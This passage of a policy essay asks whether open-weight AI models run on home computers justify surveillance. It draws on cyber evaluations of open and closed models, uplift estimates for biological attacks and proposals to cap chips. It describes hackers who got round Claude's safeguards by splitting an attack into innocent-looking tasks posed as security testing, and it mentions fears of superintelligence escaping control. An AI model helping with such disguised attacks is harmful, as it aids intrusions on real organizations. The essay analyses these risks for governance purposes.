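The other test is a simulated break-in. A model has to complete 32 steps to get through a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 but then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier, which was not the best model at the time.

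Newer closed models have gone much further. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from beginning to end. But the simulated networks have no defenders, so completing an attack on one does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

Overall, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It warned that this estimate did not predict whether open models would soon repeat the jump that closed models had made in April. According to The Decoder, British and American government testers later found that Kimi K3, a newer open model, beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models. That finding and Epoch's October estimate of a six- to seven-month lag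 suggest that the gap had stopped narrowing.

Cost does little to stop an attacker. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at the simulated break-in cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Such an attempt can use 100 million tokens. A gaming card that produced 100 tokens a second would need nearly 12 days to write that many, which a patient attacker could accept. The attempt would take less time than that, because much of the total is text that the model only has to read, which is far faster.

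The most concrete evidence of danger is a report that Epoch AI published on 29 October 2026. When programmers fix a security flaw in the Firefox browser, the fix can become public before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox for about $1,000 each, which many individuals could afford. But the attacks depend on a flaw that somebody has already found and fixed, so the browser's makers could reduce the danger by delivering updates faster.

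Open models also help defenders. The AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, calls this overstated. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

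His example fits the earlier arithmetic about software flaws, in which better tools eventually favour defenders, but only if defenders use them as much as attackers do. Hugging Face has engineers who can put a new model to work in the middle of an attack. Most hospitals do not, and a six-month lag between closed and open models gives them little time to replace old software.

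## Does private AI use call for surveillance?

On the evidence as of the end of 2026, an open-weight model on a personal computer does not meet Bostrom's definition of a Type-1 technology. It could still contribute to a Type-1 vulnerability by making some other technology easier to use. Whether that would justify monitoring private computers depends on how the model helps an attacker and whether the computer is a good place to catch the attacker.

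### The definition, clause by clause

The definition depends on how destructive a technology is, how easy it is to use, and how many people in the apocalyptic residual can get it.

A language model produces text and computer code. Text can't kill anyone directly, so in a biological attack the destructive technology would be the pathogen, and the model would be one of the attacker's tools. Code, however, can do damage itself. In 2017 Russian military intelligence released malicious software called NotPetya in Ukraine, and it spread to companies around the world. It did about $10 billion in damage, according to an American government estimate. Bostrom's threshold requires world output to be halved for more than a decade. World output is about $115 trillion a year, so halving it would take more than 5,000 attacks the size of NotPetya every year. An attack that shut down electricity grids for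 months could do much more harm, but no cyberattack has come close to that.

Anyone with a gaming graphics card can easily run an AI model, but using one to cause a catastrophe is difficult. In the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, novices with AI were an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as novices without it, though the result was also consistent with AI providing no benefit.

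Access is the part of the definition that personal inference comes closest to meeting. Most people in the apocalyptic residual who wanted such a model could buy, borrow or rent a suitable machine. If Bostrom's figure of one in a million is right, up to 8,200 people could do this.

Uplift multiplies the chance of success these people already have. The table starts from three guesses about how many of them would succeed with a pathogen that can kill over a billion people. For each guess, it shows the chance of at least one success at different levels of uplift. The 2.6 figure is the top of the trial's range for a typical task.

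| Expected successes without AI | No uplift | Uplift of 1.4 | Uplift of 2.6 | Uplift of 10 | Uplift of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0082 | 0.8% | 1.1% | 2% | 8% | 56% |
| 0.082 | 8% | 11% | 19% | 56% | over 99.9% |
| 0.82 | 56% | 68% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If "extremely likely" means a probability of 95 per cent, the expected number of successes must be about three. Reaching three from 0.82 takes less than a fourfold uplift, but reaching it from 0.0082 takes an uplift of more than 360 times. A model with a modest effect can therefore create a vulnerability only where the weapon is already nearly within reach.

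These figures use the uplift on one task as the uplift on a whole attack. If an attacker had to complete five tasks and AI made him 1.4 times as likely to succeed at each, he would be 1.4⁵, or about 5.4, times as likely to succeed overall. The trial showed no sign of such compounding, but so few people finished the central tasks that the trial could easily have missed the effect.

### Weapon, helper or inventor

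People who call AI a black ball may mean that the model is itself the weapon, that it removes one of several obstacles, or that it speeds up invention and so the discovery of other black balls. Each claim needs different evidence and calls for a different remedy.

A model small enough to run on a personal computer would itself be a weapon only if it could do enormous damage without skilled help. A convincing test would set the model against organizations with active defenders and measure how many essential services it could stop, and for how long. Neither the British simulations nor the attacks on Firefox tested anything like this, so they are not evidence that such a model could devastate civilization.

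The claim that a model removes one obstacle is more plausible. To test it, researchers need trials with and without AI, and an estimate of how many attackers the other obstacles would stop. In the earlier example of five obstacles that each stop 60 per cent of attempts, removing one raises an attacker's chance of success from about 1 per cent to 2.6 per cent. But if AI removes an obstacle that stops 99 per cent of attempts, the attacker's chance becomes a hundred times greater.

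The case of Aum Shinrikyo suggests that a lack of technical knowledge is a serious obstacle to making a biological weapon, though not the only one. The cult had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, it used a harmless vaccine strain. Good advice might have corrected some of its mistakes, but would not have supplied the skill and equipment it also needed to make an effective weapon.

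The claim about invention is that AI could make people draw from Bostrom's urn faster. If the chance of discovering a black ball is 1 per cent a year, it is 18 per cent over 20 years. If AI tripled the annual chance, the 20-year chance would be 46 per cent. To support this claim, researchers would have to show that AI speeds up dangerous discoveries more than it speeds up vaccines and other protections. Even then, surveillance of home computers would be poorly targeted, because most of the effect would probably come from companies and universities with far larger models, and an inventor who stumbled on a black ball while trying to cure a disease would not behave like the attackers that surveillance is meant to catch.

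### Dangers that do not come from lone attackers

Bostrom's AI example, the race to build superintelligence, is a Type-2a vulnerability, and a camera in every home would not slow such a race. Bostrom grants that better surveillance might help indirectly with Type-2a dangers, for example by making arms treaties easier to verify, but he thinks it could just as plausibly make them worse.

Private AI might also contribute to a Type-2b vulnerability, in which many people each do a little damage. Bostrom imagines an invention, perhaps a financial mechanism, that lets criminal enterprises grow much larger or do much more harm. Cheap AI could do something similar for fraud. He thinks most Type-2b problems don't require intensive surveillance unless the harmful behaviour is very hard to observe. What someone does on a home computer is hard to observe, but fraud has victims who can report it and payments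 that banks can trace. Police can therefore investigate many of these crimes without watching everyone who runs a model.

### Where could anyone look?

An attacker who uses a private model leaves traces in several places. The table compares what the authorities could learn at each.

| Where they look | What they could catch | Who else is exposed | Does it work after the weights have spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
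| Release of the weights | A dangerous model before anyone downloads it | Almost nobody except developers | No, not for that model |
| Sale of chips | Large collections of hardware | A few large buyers, or every gamer if the limit is very low | Partly, but people keep the chips they have |
| The device | Requests for help with an attack | Everyone with a suitable computer | Only if owners leave the monitor in place |
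| The network | Downloads and cyberattacks | Everyone online, or only the users of a protected network | For cyberattacks, but not for a model running offline |
| Later physical steps | Orders for DNA, materials and equipment | Customers of a few industries | Yes |

Developers can test a model before release without intruding on its users. But the tests may miss something, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody can make users install a later correction. If 100,000 people download a model and 99.9 per cent of them obey an order to delete it, 100 copies remain, and a compressed copy fits on a cheap memory stick.

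Controlling models at release also requires nearly every capable developer to cooperate. If 20 developers each have a 95 per cent chance of withholding a dangerous model, the chance that all of them do so is only 36 per cent. Delaying release can still be useful if governments use the time to prepare.

Records of chip sales could reveal someone assembling a data centre, but they reveal almost nothing about a person with one gaming card. If 50 million people own a suitable card and one in a million belongs to the residual, a complete register would list 50 would-be attackers with no way to tell which owners they are. Electricity use wouldn't identify them either, because an RTX 5090 draws less power than a hair dryer and also draws that power when running games.

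Monitoring software on the device could read the user's questions. It would also read everything else, and the people it was meant to catch would have the strongest reason to remove it. Suppose 95 per cent of owners leave it running but only 20 per cent of attackers do. The authorities would then read the private work of nearly everybody but miss four attackers in five. Manufacturers could make the monitor harder to remove by building it into new chips, but existing chips would remain in use for years. A chip also only performs arithmetic, which doesn't directly reveal what the user is asking about.

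Network monitoring is much more useful against hackers, because a cyberattack has to reach its target. A hospital can monitor its own network for intruders without examining anybody's home computer. But a model that gives advice about biology can run offline, and the only sign of its use may be an earlier download that millions of other people also made.

Checks on later physical steps catch an attacker whether he learned his method from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague. Besides DNA order screening, Bostrom suggests that biotechnology suppliers should check more carefully who their customers are. If lack of knowledge is the main obstacle that private AI removes, governments can respond by strengthening the remaining ones.

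These checks would fail if a home model gave people a method for making a catastrophic weapon from materials already available everywhere, because the weights would be beyond the state's control and there would be no supplier to watch. Bostrom's argument for universal surveillance would then apply, but the surveillance would have to cover kitchens and garages as well as computers. Separate monitoring of computers would add little if a state already had the High-tech Panopticon, which would show it both the attacker's screen and his workbench. Without the Panopticon, a state could not rely on monitoring computers, because an attacker would need only one unmonitored machine.

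### What hosted services can see

A company that runs a model on its own servers can read every request and update its filters as soon as it learns of a new danger.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organizations and broken into a few of them. The hackers had divided the work into innocent-looking tasks and told the model that they were testing security for a legitimate company. Anthropic noticed the pattern, closed the accounts and warned the victims. It acted too late to prevent every break-in, but no AI provider could have noticed the attack if the hackers had run a model on their own machines.

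Screening by hosted services is also surveillance. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. If a filter wrongly flagged one in 10,000 users each week, it would flag 80,000 innocent people. Refusing an innocent question does little harm, but reporting the person who asked it to the police may do a lot. Users can choose another service or a private model, which makes this screening easier to justify than a compulsory monitor in every computer.

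Attackers can also avoid hosted screening by using a private model. Screening therefore protects best against abilities that private models don't have yet. For models that run on home computers, those are the abilities developed in roughly the last 6 to 12 months, or perhaps longer for difficult work. Stricter filters could drive curious students and legitimate security researchers to private models, which would make using one even weaker evidence of bad intentions.

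Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company instead of running them at home. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer the models to customers, and names Amazon, Microsoft and smaller hosting firms. These companies could screen requests much as Anthropic does, but a customer who disliked their filters could move to a host without any.

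### How far should limits on hardware reach?

The best-known proposal to cap privately held chips comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

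The limit is far above what a person needs to run a model. A gaming card has less than half the raw speed of an H100, so someone could own more than 30 and still comply. The limit would allow even the $68,000 set of eight cards that can hold a trillion-parameter model. It makes more sense as a control on training. Sixteen H100s running at half their theoretical speed with 16-bit numbers would need about two weeks to perform 10²² calculations and about four years to perform 10²⁴.

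MIRI's researchers worry mainly that a superintelligent AI will escape human control, not that someone will misuse a model at home. They want to stop dangerous training early because governments would otherwise have to control inference too, once a model exists that can cause a catastrophe merely by running. Controlling inference "would require more invasive measures".

A fixed limit on computation becomes weaker every year as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, work that takes 16 H100s today would, in four years, take about a fifth of one H100, less computing power than a gaming card provides. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so".

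Their solution is to restrict research on more capable AI as well. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so restricting this research would intrude on far fewer people than monitoring every suitable computer. But it would require governments to suppress ideas, and Bostrom's easy nukes story gives several reasons to expect the ideas to leak or occur to someone else. The agreement could delay the day when home computers become dangerous, but it offers no way to withdraw a dangerous model that people have already downloaded.

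*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that the people in charge of powerful hardware report their AI computation to national agencies and an international agency. Its standards would cover running models as well as training them, but only above a threshold of computation. The international agency could lower its limits as algorithms improved. As with MIRI's plan, a limit that keeps falling will eventually reach ordinary computers unless somebody decides where to stop.

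In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues consider chips a promising way to govern AI because the most advanced ones are detectable and come from a few manufacturers. But they advise governments to leave small-scale AI computing alone and to build privacy protections into any controls they adopt. This advice protects nearly all personal inference, but it also means that controls on chips will miss small models, so other measures have to deal with any that turn out to be dangerous.

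### The case for resilience

Several critics think that even controlling access to models is a mistake. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model often lacks the information needed to distinguish harmful use from harmless use. A request for a persuasive email, for instance, does not show whether the email is for marketing or fraud. An email filter at the receiving end has more information. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that restricting AI to a few companies creates single points of failure, and they would rather strengthen defences throughout society.

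Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, reaches a similar conclusion in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling, so attempts to keep it scarce can only delay its spread. She calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments to use it to prepare.

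For home computers the buffer may be only 6 to 12 months. The American policy on DNA screening takes full effect about eleven months after the White House issued it, and the policy itself followed years of work on earlier rules. A government that waited for a new capability before planning would probably run out of time. Toner's approach therefore works best when officials start strengthening defences before they know exactly which model will make them necessary.

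Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI education group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing and monitoring AI development would concentrate power in the few organizations allowed to use the best models. He compares general-purpose models to computers and pens, whose makers cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse them, and would regulate harmful applications instead. This is a powerful objection to permanent restrictions, but it is less persuasive against a short delay for independent testing, which need not determine who may use the model afterwards.

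Seger and colleagues doubt that openness will help defenders more than attackers in AI, as it usually has in ordinary open-source software. Flaws in a model are harder to fix than flaws in a program, and a malicious user has no reason to install the fix. They accept that openness has brought large benefits, including outside scrutiny and wider control over AI. For models that are too dangerous to publish immediately, they recommend gradual release and special access for researchers.

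MIRI's researchers are much more confident than Bostrom, and consider it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against. They give biological weapons as a possible example, and the evidence there does favour attackers. But a biological attack usually requires materials and equipment, so people who prefer resilience can still support monitoring DNA suppliers without monitoring private computers.

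### What governments have proposed

By early December 2026, the main government proposals concerned developers, chips and foreign models, not what people type into a model at home. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that American senators were negotiating a bill in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws on AI. Blocking a dangerous open-weight model before release could be effective, but the power would come too late for weights already in circulation.

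The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would affect individuals more directly. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill would permanently prohibit people from developing, acquiring or distributing superintelligent systems, and companies would need authorization to develop or distribute certain advanced models. A new federal department could order dangerous systems to be taken off the internet or disabled. Individuals who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, even if they did not work for an AI company.

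An ordinary model on a gaming card is not superintelligent, so a ban on acquiring superintelligence would not affect most people who run AI privately. If a superintelligent system could ever run on a home computer, the penalties might discourage curious or careless users but would do little to deter the apocalyptic residual. Enforcers would also face all the difficulties of finding secret copies.

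Other American proposals would encourage open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation that would promote American models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute suggests protecting AI companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on security, provided they release capable open-weight models on a schedule after independent risk evaluations. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that restrictions on open models currently threaten innovation and liberty more than the models threaten security.

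In November the chairmen of two House committees recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and high-risk infrastructure. Their seven-month investigation found that these models had become widespread in the American economy but the extent of their use was hard to track, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. If congressional investigators struggle to count the models that large companies use, they would find it much harder to count those on private machines.

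The newest American chip controls apply to data centres. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says its November rule is meant to stop foreign companies from getting around export restrictions by renting computing power in other countries. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives a company based in China, or in certain other countries, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026), equivalent to about 760 H100s. Exporters are also expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers.

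The rule also formally rescinds a January 2025 rule and removes its export control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This makes little difference to personal inference because the old control exempted published weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

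China may itself restrict releases. In October its government proposed export controls on AI technologies that could cover models trained with 10²⁶ calculations, models with at least two trillion parameters, and models among the world's top ten on relevant rankings. The consultation ran until 15 November. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the controls would not restrict access through websites and other hosted services. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is showing it can cut off the supply, but is not doing so now. Models that fit on a gaming card have far fewer than two trillion parameters, so that threshold would not cover them.

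The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, even if they publish the weights. It exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties it places on users.

An American licensing system for weights would also face a constitutional question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any such system should include the protections that speech receives. The next Congress will have to decide how much to regulate. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that the shape of AI legislation is still unclear. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and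 their supporters will have to reintroduce them.
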